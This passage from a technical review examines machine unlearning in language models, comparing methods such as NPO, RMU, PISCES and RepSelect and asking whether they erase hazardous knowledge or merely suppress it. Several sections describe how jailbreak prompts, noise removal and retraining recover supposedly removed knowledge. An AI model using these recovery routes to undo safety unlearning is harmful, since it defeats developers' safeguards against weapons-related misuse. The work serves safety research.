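In ordinary training, a model with weights θ learns to give a high probability π_θ(y|x) to the text y that follows a prompt x. Gradient ascent reverses this on the forget set F by minimising

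L_GA = E_F[log π_θ(y|x)]

where E_F is the average over the forget set. On its own it soon ruins the model, so developers usually add a retain term:

L = L_GA + λL_retain

The retain term is either the ordinary training loss on the retain set, as in the gradient difference method, or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set. The number λ sets the retain term's weight.

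Gradient ascent lowers the logarithm of the right answer's probability, which has no lower limit, so the training never reaches a natural end. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that its steps don't shrink either. In a simple classifier, the push on the right answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability. That is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.999 when p is 0.001, so the push is about ten times as strong when the probability is already close to zero. In the paper's experiments on TOFU, a dataset about invented authors, models trained this way quickly lost their general ability and wrote gibberish.

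Their alternative, NPO, minimises

L_NPO = (2/β) E_F[log(1 + (π_θ/π_ref)^β)]

where π_ref is the original model's probability for the same text and β is a positive constant. The formula comes from DPO, a method that trains a model to prefer one response to another. NPO keeps only the unwanted response. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

This weight starts at 1 and, with β = 1, falls to 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely than before unlearning. Of the methods tested on forgetting a tenth of the TOFU authors, only NPO with a retain term came statistically close to a retrained model and still kept most of the model's general ability.

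The losses for gradient ascent and NPO depend only on the model's output. If the forget set includes the fact that the Colosseum is in Italy, the loss falls by the same amount whether the early MLPs stop adding "Italy" to the Colosseum's representation, attention stops extracting it, or a late layer subtracts it from the final scores. NPO is gentler because its updates shrink as the answer becomes less likely, but this also means that training changes little once the answer is unlikely, even if most of the stored association remains.

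RMU measures a hidden state instead. Its loss, which *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives in full, is

L_RMU = E_F‖h_θ(x) − cu‖² + α E_R‖h_θ(x) − h_ref(x)‖²

Here h_θ(x) is the vector at one chosen layer, h_ref(x) is the original model's vector at the same place, and E_R is the average over the retain set. The direction u is random but fixed throughout training, and c sets the target vector's length. The first term pushes hidden states on hazardous text towards this meaningless vector, and the second keeps hidden states on other text where they were.

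The answer doesn't appear in this loss. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains that training can change the chosen layer's vector through earlier layers too, but later layers have no effect on that vector, so the loss gives no reason to change them. Later layers keep their stored associations, but on hazardous text they receive a cue that matches none of them. The strength of the disruption is adjustable. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), a larger c lowered scores on the hazardous-knowledge test WMDP further, but it also caused a significant drop on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

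### Noise in the residual stream

An examination of one RMU model, based on the seven-billion-parameter Zephyr, found that its activations on hazardous prompts differed sharply from the original model's at the layer the loss targets, and were much larger in magnitude there. RMU had in effect trained the model to add a lot of noise to the residual stream whenever the subject was hazardous, and the model then produced strings of disconnected words.

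Removing the noise mostly restored coherent answers. It also recovered about 71% of the score the model had lost on WMDP's biology questions and about 45% of the loss on cybersecurity. Much of RMU's effect in this model was therefore suppression, because the intervention only removed noise and could not have supplied missing knowledge.

It is less clear what happened to the rest. RMU changed the value vectors of some MLP neurons, so neurons that used to help with hazardous questions may now write noise instead. In that case, removing the noise would not restore their old contribution. Preliminary checks of this were inconclusive. The knowledge may also survive in a form that this intervention didn't reach, which would fit the high recovery rates that Deeb and Roger measured when they retrained a different RMU model. The examination took only a few days and covered a single model, so the percentages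 are rough guides to RMU in general.

### Value vectors that barely change

Methods that train on the output leave a different trace. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used DPO and gradient difference to make LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B forget ten well-known concepts each. They then put back one kind of component at a time, in five neighbouring layers, and measured how far this returned the model to its original predictions:

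recovery = 1 − D_restored / D_unlearned

D is the average squared difference from the original model's logits over the next 30 tokens. A score of 0 means that putting the component back did nothing to restore the original predictions, and 1 means that it restored them completely.

Restoring the MLPs' value vectors gave a score below 0.001 at every depth. Restoring the neurons' activations, which set how strongly each value vector contributes, gave 0.8 or more when done in the last two or three layers. Restoring attention outputs gave more than 0.3 in the middle layers and more than 0.4 in the deep ones. Restoring both attention outputs and activations gave more than 0.9.

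These results are better evidence of where the model changed than of what knowledge survived. Copying in the original model's activations so close to the output would restore much of that model's behaviour even if the unlearned model had lost the facts completely. The experiment also doesn't distinguish between neurons whose keys have changed and neurons that receive a different input. It does show that the unlearning didn't work by rewriting value vectors.

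*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model that had learned its facts by fine-tuning. In the five languages compared, hidden states before and after unlearning stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers, with a slightly larger change for Chinese, and then diverged sharply. However, high similarity can hide a small change that matters. If a vector moves perpendicular to itself by a tenth of its length, its cosine similarity with the original is still 0.995.

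In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark to look for traces of specific concepts. They searched the same two models for value vectors that promote words about a single subject. One in LLaMA, for example, promotes "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand". They kept a vector only if adding random noise to it changed the model's answers about that concept much more than its answers about others. This left 285 concept vectors, all in the middle and upper layers.

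They then applied a range of unlearning methods. The table shows some results for LLaMA. Token overlap compares the 200 words that a concept vector promotes most before unlearning with the 200 it promotes most afterwards, and a score of 1 means the lists are identical. The last two columns use BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of an answer matches the model's answer before unlearning.

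| Method | Token overlap | Cosine similarity | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| NPO with a retain term | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
| MEMIT, adapted to remove facts | 0.813 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Damage to the concept vector alone | 0.022 | 0.179 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

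The first three methods greatly changed what the model wrote about the concept but barely changed its concept vector. Even when NPO was restricted to the matrices that contain the value vectors, the overlap was 0.983. Directly damaging the concept vector destroyed the trace but changed the answers less, presumably because other weights also held knowledge of the concept. It also wasn't very selective, since answers about other concepts changed almost as much.

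The concept vectors were also still active after unlearning. On questions about ten concepts, their average activation was 2.50 in the original LLaMA, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. Two handwritten jailbreak prompts raised it to about 3.1 after gradient difference and 2.1 after DPO. Hong and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks work by reactivating suppressed knowledge. But the same prompts raised activation in the original model by a similar amount, and a third type of jailbreak, which asks the question in a less common language, lowered it in all three models. Higher activation can therefore explain only some of these attacks.

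An intact value vector doesn't always mean an intact fact. In the store of three capitals, the vector for Paris could remain unchanged after the link from France was gone. The Harry Potter vector holds more than a single answer because it ties several related words together, but it doesn't specify who wrote the books or who Harry's friends are. The benchmark also includes only concepts with a strong vector of their own and doesn't cover attention. It can show that a method has left something behind, but a method could erase every concept vector and still leave facts elsewhere.

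### Neurons that oppose the answer

Because recall is a sum of many contributions, training can lower an answer's score by five points either by removing contributions worth five points or by adding new ones worth minus five. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the second outcome. They estimated each neuron's influence on the answer as

A = h · ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the answer. They count as a neuron every number in the outputs of the attention and MLP matrices. A positive A means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative A means that it opposes it.

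In one study, researchers used five methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, to make Llama 3.2 3B forget facts about celebrities. In most cases, opposition to the answer grew much more than support for it shrank, although unlearning should mainly weaken the neurons that support the answer. The new opposition appeared mainly in the query and key parts of attention, which determine what information moves between tokens. After gradient difference, support for the answer increased in places.

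Part of this pattern could come from the measure. A small change in an answer's score changes its probability P in proportion to P(1 − P), which is about 0.05 when P is 0.95 and 0.21 when P is 0.3. When an answer has become less probable, neurons can therefore show stronger influences in both directions even if none has changed its role.

A second test avoids this problem. Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the middle and later layers and checked whether the right answer ranked above a random wrong one, which would happen half the time by chance. After unlearning with gradient difference, the right answer ranked higher only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27, far enough below chance to show that the model still had some information about it.

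Their own method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to gradient difference whenever opposition to the answer changes, so training has to lower the answer's probability mainly by reducing support. The same logit lens test then gave results close to 50%. The model's accuracy on facts it was supposed to keep was 84.7%, compared with 81.0% for plain gradient difference and 89.2% before unlearning, and its general ability fell by about one point. The unlearning also held up better under retraining. After the researchers retrained the model on a tenth of the forget set, it answered 15% of the other forgotten questions correctly, compared with 48% for gradient difference. The test used only questions the unlearned models had got wrong, so a low score could partly mean that the model's answers are hard to change. The gain was also smaller on TOFU. Still, these results suggest that a different loss can avoid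 some of the suppression with little damage to the model's other knowledge and abilities.

### Why suppression is the cheaper solution

Gradient descent starts from the trained weights and makes whatever small changes lower the loss fastest, whether they erase a fact or only hide it. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that a minor change in the last layers can shift the output probabilities a great deal without altering the underlying representations. A retain term also penalizes changes to earlier layers, because facts share neurons and dimensions there, and disturbing them raises the loss on what the model should keep.

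This trade-off is easy to see in very small networks. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained a network to compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. Because there were fewer numbers than features, features had to share directions. In the clearest case, the researchers placed two features, A and B, at opposite ends of the same line and tried to make the network stop outputting B.

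Erasing B's direction from the hidden numbers removed B but more than doubled the error on A, from 0.020 to 0.046. Training only the output side to suppress B left A's error unchanged, but the signal for B was still there, below the threshold at which the output responds. Before suppression, an input with B scored higher than one without it 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Suppression lowered this to 50%, and restoring a single number, the old bias of B's output, raised it back to 82%.

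When the researchers also trained the hidden representation, however, B's contribution to it shrank to about a hundredth of its former size. A linear probe could then barely detect B, though a more flexible probe still could in 72% of comparisons, down from 93%. The shrinkage came mainly from training the other 15 outputs, not from the penalty on B's output. B shrank just as much when the researchers trained only those 15 outputs, and not at all when they did the same with B absent from the inputs. B occurred independently of the other features, so it only added noise to the other outputs, and reducing it made them more accurate.

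Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models behave the same way. A fact about a pathogen helps to predict a great deal of ordinary biology, whereas B was useless for predicting anything else, and this difference could matter a lot. Retain training on ordinary biology text would presumably preserve the fact instead of gradually erasing it.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks whose weights people can read directly. Each network learned to recognise a logical formula made of several clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". The researchers treated each clause as a piece of knowledge. They applied gradient ascent until the network no longer recognised one clause but still recognised the rest.

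The weights that encoded the lost clause had hardly moved. Their cosine distance from the originals was at most 0.002, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. Further training on only the other clauses revived the lost one in 46% of runs, and the weights moved almost entirely back along the path they had taken during unlearning. This suggests training on retained knowledge restored the shared structure, since random drift would have moved the weights in many other directions too.

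They also trained a second network to imitate the first, using data that left out the clause. Its weights were unrelated to the first network's, but that alone doesn't show the clause was gone, because two networks can encode the same clause in different neurons. However, training the second network on the other clauses never brought back the missing one, because it had no earlier encoding of that clause to restore.

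In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers. After most methods, they could restore the model's ability to recognize the forgotten class by using features that remained inside it, but they could not do so after whole layers were reset.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Stronger training can make a language model lose knowledge rather than just suppress it, but may also destroy the model's other abilities. Xu and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic if performance on the retain set also collapses, and reversible if brief further training restores performance on the forget set. The ideal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

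The main experiments used Yi-6B, with research abstracts and computer code as the text to forget. A single unlearning request usually caused a modest drop in accuracy that was easy to reverse, and the model's internal representations stayed nearly the same. Results varied more after a long series of requests. The table shows accuracy in per cent after unlearning and after relearning. The original model scored 78.9 on the forget set and 65.5 on the retain set.

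| Unlearning | Relearning data | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, small steps, 100 requests | Forget set | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, steps six times larger, 100 requests | Forget set | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 |
| Gradient difference on selected weights, 50 requests | Unrelated text | 27.8 → 31.5 | 51.4 → 53.5 |

In the first row, the model recovered nearly everything it seems to have lost. Relearning used the forget set, so some of the 80%, which is slightly above the original score, may be new learning. The recovery on the retain set is better evidence that the knowledge was still in the model, because relearning used none of that text. The model's activations also support this. Xu and colleagues measured how far they had moved along their two main directions of variation, averaged over all layers. The distance was about 12 in the first case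 and 133 in the second, where relearning failed. Accuracy collapses in much the same way in both cases, so the internal measurement gives an earlier warning of which losses are permanent.

The second row probably shows real destruction of the knowledge, but the model is useless. The third row comes closest to the ideal. The researchers changed only the weights that an existing method, WAGLE, had identified as most influential. Forget-set accuracy dropped by 51 points and recovered by less than four, while retain-set accuracy dropped by 14. When they used milder settings and relearned on part of the retain set, accuracy on the forgotten text rose from 37.8% to 46.9%, and retain-set accuracy was still down about seven points.

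Xu and colleagues call this forgetting only "seemingly" irreversible. Neither kind of relearning used any of the forgotten text, but in their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

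## Whether targeting the storage site makes removal last

When training can change any of a model's weights, it often hides a fact instead of erasing it. If researchers knew where the model stores the fact, they could change only the weights there. The most direct test of what research on recall contributes to removal is whether these targeted changes last longer, and the first results were discouraging.

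### Tracing does not predict where edits work

ROME edits a middle MLP layer because causal tracing had shown large effects there on average. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and found that many had large effects in the first three layers or in layers 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. They then used ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time, for nine different layers, and measured success as

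rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. If tracing showed where to edit, an edit to a given layer should work best for facts with a strong tracing effect in that layer. At layer 6, which ROME uses in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. In most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

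ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But this can't be the only reason tracing explained so little, because other measures of success gave similar results. Hase and colleagues also tried four other versions of the task and three other editing methods. One version, fact erasure, is the closest to unlearning because it lowers the probability of the true answer instead of raising that of a false one. Across all versions and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

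Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that only some happen to do so. A strong edit in one layer may then override what several others contribute. Causal tracing would then show where a model carries information, but not where a change most affects the output. They acknowledge a difficulty with this explanation. Later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, so it is surprising that an edit works almost anywhere.

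These results are less discouraging for removal than they look. An edit often leaves the old fact in the model, so removing that fact would still require finding the layers that hold it.

### Training only the lookup layers

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, but they think the problem is the kind of localisation it uses. Methods that select parts of the model by their effect on the output tend to pick the extraction stage. Changing that stage blocks one way of reading an attribute but leaves the attribute in the subject's vector. Guo and colleagues therefore trained only the MLPs of the lookup stage, which put the attribute in that vector.

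They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B. For 1,567 athletes and their sports, they trained probes on every layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two. CounterFact has too many different answers for these probes, so they used path patching instead, a form of activation patching that changes only the signal passing from one part of the model to another. They first found the heads and MLPs that directly affect the answer's score, then the MLPs that affect it most through those heads and MLPs.

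They fine-tuned the chosen layers to give false answers for 16 or 64 facts, with extra loss terms to protect other facts and ordinary text. For comparison, they fine-tuned the parts picked out by causal tracing or by attribution patching, a faster approximation of it. They also compared against fine-tuning random parts, all MLPs, and the whole model.

In a separate task, they trained the models to stop naming basketball as the sport of any basketball player. The table shows how often the true answer came back (in per cent) and the MMLU score.

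| Weights trained | Completing a sentence | Choosing among four sports | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Parts chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Parts chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

After training on the output-based parts, changing the format alone brought back most of the answers. Targeting the storage site has a much smaller advantage over training the whole model than over training those parts. The right answer was always "basketball", so a model that only avoided the word would score below the 25% expected from guessing.

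The editing task was harder because each athlete got one of the other two sports at random. To test recovery, Guo and colleagues retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. They also trained probes on athletes whose sport the model was meant to keep, and applied them to the edited athletes. After output-based edits, the probes still detected the true sport in early layers almost every time. After edits to the lookup layers, they detected the true sport least often, and detected the false sport earlier than in any other condition.

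The probe results fit the idea that lookup edits change the information available to later layers. The retraining result is harder to interpret. With three sports, a model that had lost all information would still be right about a third of the time, so a score of 20% presumably means that many of the false answers persisted. Part of the resistance may come from how strongly the model learned those answers. More importantly, models were "competitive" in the same test when Guo and colleagues trained the whole network, all MLPs or even random parts. The gap between 20% and 63% is therefore better evidence of the weakness of output-based localisation than of any advantage in targeting the lookup layers.

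The results on the other tasks are inconclusive. When the model was edited to say that all the players of one sport were golfers, every version relearned the true sport completely, because retraining on half the players reveals the answer for the rest. On CounterFact, no version recovered more than 7%, whichever part of the model had been trained. Guo and colleagues conclude that their CounterFact test was too weak. They retrained on at most 32 facts for 20 steps, whereas Deeb and Roger used 628 questions.

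### The layer differs from one answer to the next

Any method that works on a fixed set of layers relies on facts passing through the network in much the same way. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one fine-tuned on all the invented authors in TOFU and the other, a reference model, on all but 5% of the data. On the missing part, the reference model predicted 61% of the answer tokens, presumably guessing many of them from the wording. Copying in the first model's vector at the last position raised this to 100%. The layer from which copying worked reliably varied widely from token to token.

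RMU and similar methods train on a single layer, but the answer will form before that layer for some inputs and after it for others. TULIP uses the logit lens to estimate the right layer for each token, then trains the vector there to be perpendicular to the answer's unembedding vector. In a test of removing a tenth of TOFU, its outputs were much closer to a retrained model's than those of the other methods. The usual measure is a p-value for the difference between the two models, and TULIP scored 0.72, compared with 0.16 for the next best method.

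However, copying the vector at the last position shows when the answer has arrived there, but not which weights supplied it. The loss also targets what the logit lens can decode, and Lee and colleagues found that later layers can still decode an answer when the lens no longer can. Kim and colleagues report that the unlearning survives paraphrased questions and storing the weights at lower precision, but neither test involved retraining the model.

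### Erasing concept directions from MLP weights

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) introduces PISCES, a method that changes the value vectors of MLP neurons, which most unlearning methods leave almost untouched. One value vector often mixes several concepts, so PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to split each vector into features. It then looks for features that promote words about the target, such as "Greek" and "Athens" for Greek culture. After a person checks the list of features, the method rewrites every value vector that contains enough of a listed feature.

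The rewriting reverses the feature rather than simply deleting it. If m is the largest amount of the feature in any value vector, PISCES sets the amount to −μm, and the researchers tried values of μ from 4 to 50. The edited neurons therefore push against the concept whenever they activate. This changes the stored values, but it also adds the kind of opposition that Yang, Kim and colleagues found after ordinary unlearning.

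Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To test whether the erased knowledge could be recovered, they retrained the models on text about each concept after filtering out sentences that might answer the test questions. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's.

| Model | Method | Target concept | Target after retraining | Similar subjects | MMLU |
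|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 51.5 | 84.1 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 21.8 | 79.4 | 77.2 | 92.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MEMIT | 16.1 | 52.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 65.4 | 87.6 | 99.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 8.3 | 93.2 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MEMIT | 24.5 | 100.8 | 58.7 | 92.8 |

PISCES's removal lasted longer than RMU's in both models. MEMIT's lasted equally well in Gemma but damaged other knowledge much more. Even with PISCES, retraining restored more than half of the original accuracy in both models. The models may have inferred some answers from the retraining text, and there was no reference model to rule this out, but too much accuracy returned to call the concepts removed. On direct questions, PISCES has little advantage over RMU. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) tested both methods with open-ended questions on eight concepts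 and found accuracies in Gemma of 6.5 for PISCES and 8.2 for RMU, and in Llama of 5.3 for PISCES and 4.8 for RMU.

The method also depends on which features the autoencoder has learned. It worked best for golf, baseball and Ireland, which had clear features of their own, and poorly for uranium, which did not. This is a drawback for hazardous subjects, because a developer has to remove specific concepts whether or not they have clear features.

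Some claims of erasure rest on much weaker evidence. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) find a direction in MLP activations that marks a person or other subject, weaken it, and train the model to imitate the refusals that result. They call the result "true erasure" if the model names the subject in at most 5% of its replies and gives the name little probability early in an answer. Their training loss directly lowers the name's probability, so a model can meet both criteria without losing any knowledge of the subject.

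### Avoiding what facts have in common

A different approach asks which directions within a weight matrix belong to the fact. An ordinary training step changes a matrix by

ΔW = Σₜ gₜaₜᵀ

where aₜ is the matrix's input at token t and gₜ is the gradient at its output. This is a sum of outer products, as in Kohonen's memory, with the input as the key. Most of that key isn't specific to the fact. In a small Llama model, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* found that unlearning the capital of France weakened the capital of Spain 84% as strongly, because the two sentences produce nearly the same activations. The effect on the French fact in other languages was often smaller. It was 54% in German and 16% in Russian, so a developer might have to unlearn each fact in several languages.

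CIR finds the most common directions in the activations and gradients and projects them out before computing the update, which should then mainly affect the target. The explanation for reversibility is that ordinary unlearning damages shared concepts, which any text from the same field can repair. On hazardous biology questions from WMDP, the drop in accuracy that remained after retraining was 80 times as large with CIR as with the best existing method, and CIR disturbed predictions on ordinary text far less. The ratio is so large partly because the other method barely lowered accuracy. The test set was also small. The researchers retrained on 80% of the facts and tested on the rest, which would be about 22 of the 112 biology questions.

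Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) developed the idea further and tested it more widely in *RepSelect*. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 50 directions in which activations on the biology forget set vary most also accounted for 36% of the variance on the retain set. When they retrained the model on the forget set, 34% of the weight change they analysed fell in those 50 directions. Existing unlearning methods put 33–41% of their changes there, compared with about 6% for RepSelect. Retraining therefore works on much the same directions as existing methods and can undo those methods' changes.

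It does this by damping common directions instead of removing them. With vᵢ as the i-th strongest direction and λᵢ as its strength (a singular value of the accumulated gradient), the activation a becomes

a′ = a − Σᵢ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ)⟨a, vᵢ⟩vᵢ

where the sum usually covers 512 directions and λ_min is the smallest of their strengths. A direction 20 times as strong as the weakest keeps a twentieth of its component. The method treats the gradients in the same way. The matrix C⁻¹ in ROME's formula has a similar purpose, which is to keep a change away from what many keys share.

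Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five other methods in three models of 8 to 16 billion parameters. Three of the five datasets tested knowledge from pretraining: hazardous biology, cybersecurity, and facts about real people. They stopped each method once it had disturbed the models' behavior on ordinary text by the same small amount, then retrained the models on separate examples and recorded the highest answer probability reached. In every case, RepSelect reduced this probability 4 to 40 times as much as the best alternative, and MMLU scores stayed within 1–2% of the original. For biology in Llama, the probability per token was 0.017 after unlearning and 0.033 after retraining. Retraining designed around RepSelect's own method raised it only to 0.023.

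These are the best results so far for unlearning real knowledge after training. As with CIR, though, some of the methods used for comparison unlearn almost nothing under such a strict limit. Retraining is also a weak test of RepSelect in particular, because it can miss facts that have been hidden one by one, and RepSelect may hide facts this way since it deliberately avoids shared directions. Patching activations into another model, as Lee and colleagues do, would help to tell hidden facts from erased ones.

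### Deleting directions that most text rarely uses

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) try to remove text that a model can recite word for word. They remove parts of a weight matrix without first choosing which facts to remove. The curvature of a direction in the weights is roughly how fast the loss rises when the weights move along it. Directions that many texts use have high average curvature, while a direction that serves a single memorised passage has low average curvature because it matters a lot for that passage but very little for most other text.

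The researchers estimate this from the activations entering a matrix and the gradients at its output. If vⱼ and uᵢ are the main directions of variation of the two, with variances μⱼ and λᵢ, the matrix is

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ

and the curvature of each term is about λᵢμⱼ. They keep the terms with the highest curvature until these make up 60% of the total, and delete the rest. In OLMo-2 7B, they did this in three MLP layers. The model had completed 99.9% of a set of memorised passages exactly, and afterwards it completed 3.4%. For historical quotations that played no part in the procedure, the figure was 16.1%, compared with 60% for a method that learns from examples which weights to remove. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

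The side effects show what else depends on such directions.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Among facts, accuracy fell most on rare ones. It dropped by 78% for the CEOs of companies but hardly changed for the largest cities of countries. A developer can't use this procedure to remove rare hazardous facts without losing many harmless ones.

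Deleting terms adds no opposing signal, so it looks more like removal than most unlearning methods do. But Merullo and colleagues tested durability by varying the position of the prompt, which can't show whether retraining would bring the passages back. Kohonen's simulation is a reason for caution, since the simulated store recalled a pattern even with most of its connections missing.

### What "where" means, and how far the methods reach

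If "where a fact is stored" means the layers in which a change alters the answer, experiments by Hase and colleagues suggest that nearly any layer qualifies, so such a location is of little use for removal. If it means the layers that write an attribute into the subject's vector, probes by Guo and colleagues give that meaning some support, but removal by training the whole model lasted about as long. The results on durability favour a finer-grained meaning, the directions within the weights that a fact shares with few others. CIR and RepSelect work on those directions, and the deletions by Merullo and colleagues suggest that rare facts depend on them. PISCES also edits directions, but it chooses them by the words they promote, and much of the removed knowledge returned.

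This is expected of an associative memory, where only the key distinguishes one stored pair from another. Facts stored in a geometric arrangement may not have their own directions, which would leave a selective method less to target.

None of these methods has been shown to remove knowledge at scale. Guo and colleagues edited at most 64 facts in the tests where retraining could be informative, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts. RepSelect's forget set for biology covers 189 facts in 567 sentences, with three paraphrases of each fact. Making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more, according to the paper on CIR, and the existing collections of text consist mostly of harmless material. Experts would have to write better ones, and publishing them would be a security risk.

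## Why hazardous knowledge is more than a set of facts

Even a complete list of dangerous facts would leave out much of what makes a model dangerous. Most recall experiments use facts about athletes, landmarks or capitals, each with one short answer. A complicated technical task also requires procedures, which put many steps in the right order, and the judgement to notice when a step has gone wrong and decide what to try next. Part of this skill is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and find it hard to put into words. A baker can write a bread recipe in a few lines, but recognising when the dough has risen enough takes experience.

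Hazardous tasks require judgement, which nobody can list in a forget set the way they can list birthplaces. Much of the knowledge behind these tasks is also ordinary science that students, doctors and network administrators use every day.

### What WMDP measures

The standard test for unlearning hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with RMU. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which specialists wrote at a cost of more than $200,000.

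The researchers deliberately left the most dangerous knowledge out of the WMDP questions, because a public test of it would help attackers. The questions instead cover knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms one part of it, and the researchers dropped any question that a specialist flagged as sensitive. They hope that a method that removes this related knowledge will also remove the most dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues report that models with lower WMDP scores were also less capable of malicious use.

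They argue that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps, but that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help. The second inference is unreliable after unlearning. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) lowered a model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, by redirecting its activations as it ran. This method didn't change the weights, so they still held all the knowledge they had before.

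The multiple-choice format is another limit, because choosing among four options doesn't show whether a model can write a plan, answer follow-up questions or find the mistake in someone's work. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), which tests unlearning on all three WMDP subjects, acknowledges that its results would need further validation for open-ended answers.

Deeb and Roger filtered WMDP before using it, for two reasons. Some of its questions test skills, so a model might work out the answer without having stored it. Others rely on the same piece of information, so retraining on one question could teach the model the answer to another. Their high recovery rates therefore apply to recalling facts, not to skills. On the full test, a model that had lost every relevant fact might still use reasoning to score above the 25% expected from guessing, so that score is not quite the right baseline.

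### Facts that follow from other facts

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* measured how much inference from related facts weakens unlearning, using 200 encyclopedic facts in each of two models with seven to eight billion parameters. After unlearning, the researchers asked each model about related facts and collected those its answers still affirmed, in chains of up to three links. A stronger model then rated from 0 to 5 how well the target fact followed from these facts alone. The researchers scored each unlearning method by the average relative fall in this rating.

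Counting removed facts that the model could still infer lowered the measured effectiveness of removal by at least 20% in most settings, and by more than 30% in over half of them. Facts to which the model assigned low confidence also contributed to these inferences. In one case, a model no longer affirmed that the architects B+H created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it still associated the firm with a property company, Brookfield Office Properties, and identified that company as the building's owner.

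Those two facts make the firm a good guess, but they don't prove it designed the building. The stronger model also did the reasoning, so the result shows what a capable user could infer from the unlearned model's answers. The unlearned model might not make the connection itself. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) proposes a test built on six patterns of inference, including cases where a fact survives under an alias or an equivalent description.

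### Reasoning before answering

A model can connect facts more easily if it can write down intermediate steps. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for their simplified transformers. To follow a chain of relations, such a model needs either an MLP that grows with the total number of facts or embeddings that grow exponentially with the length of the chain, unless it writes out each intermediate answer.

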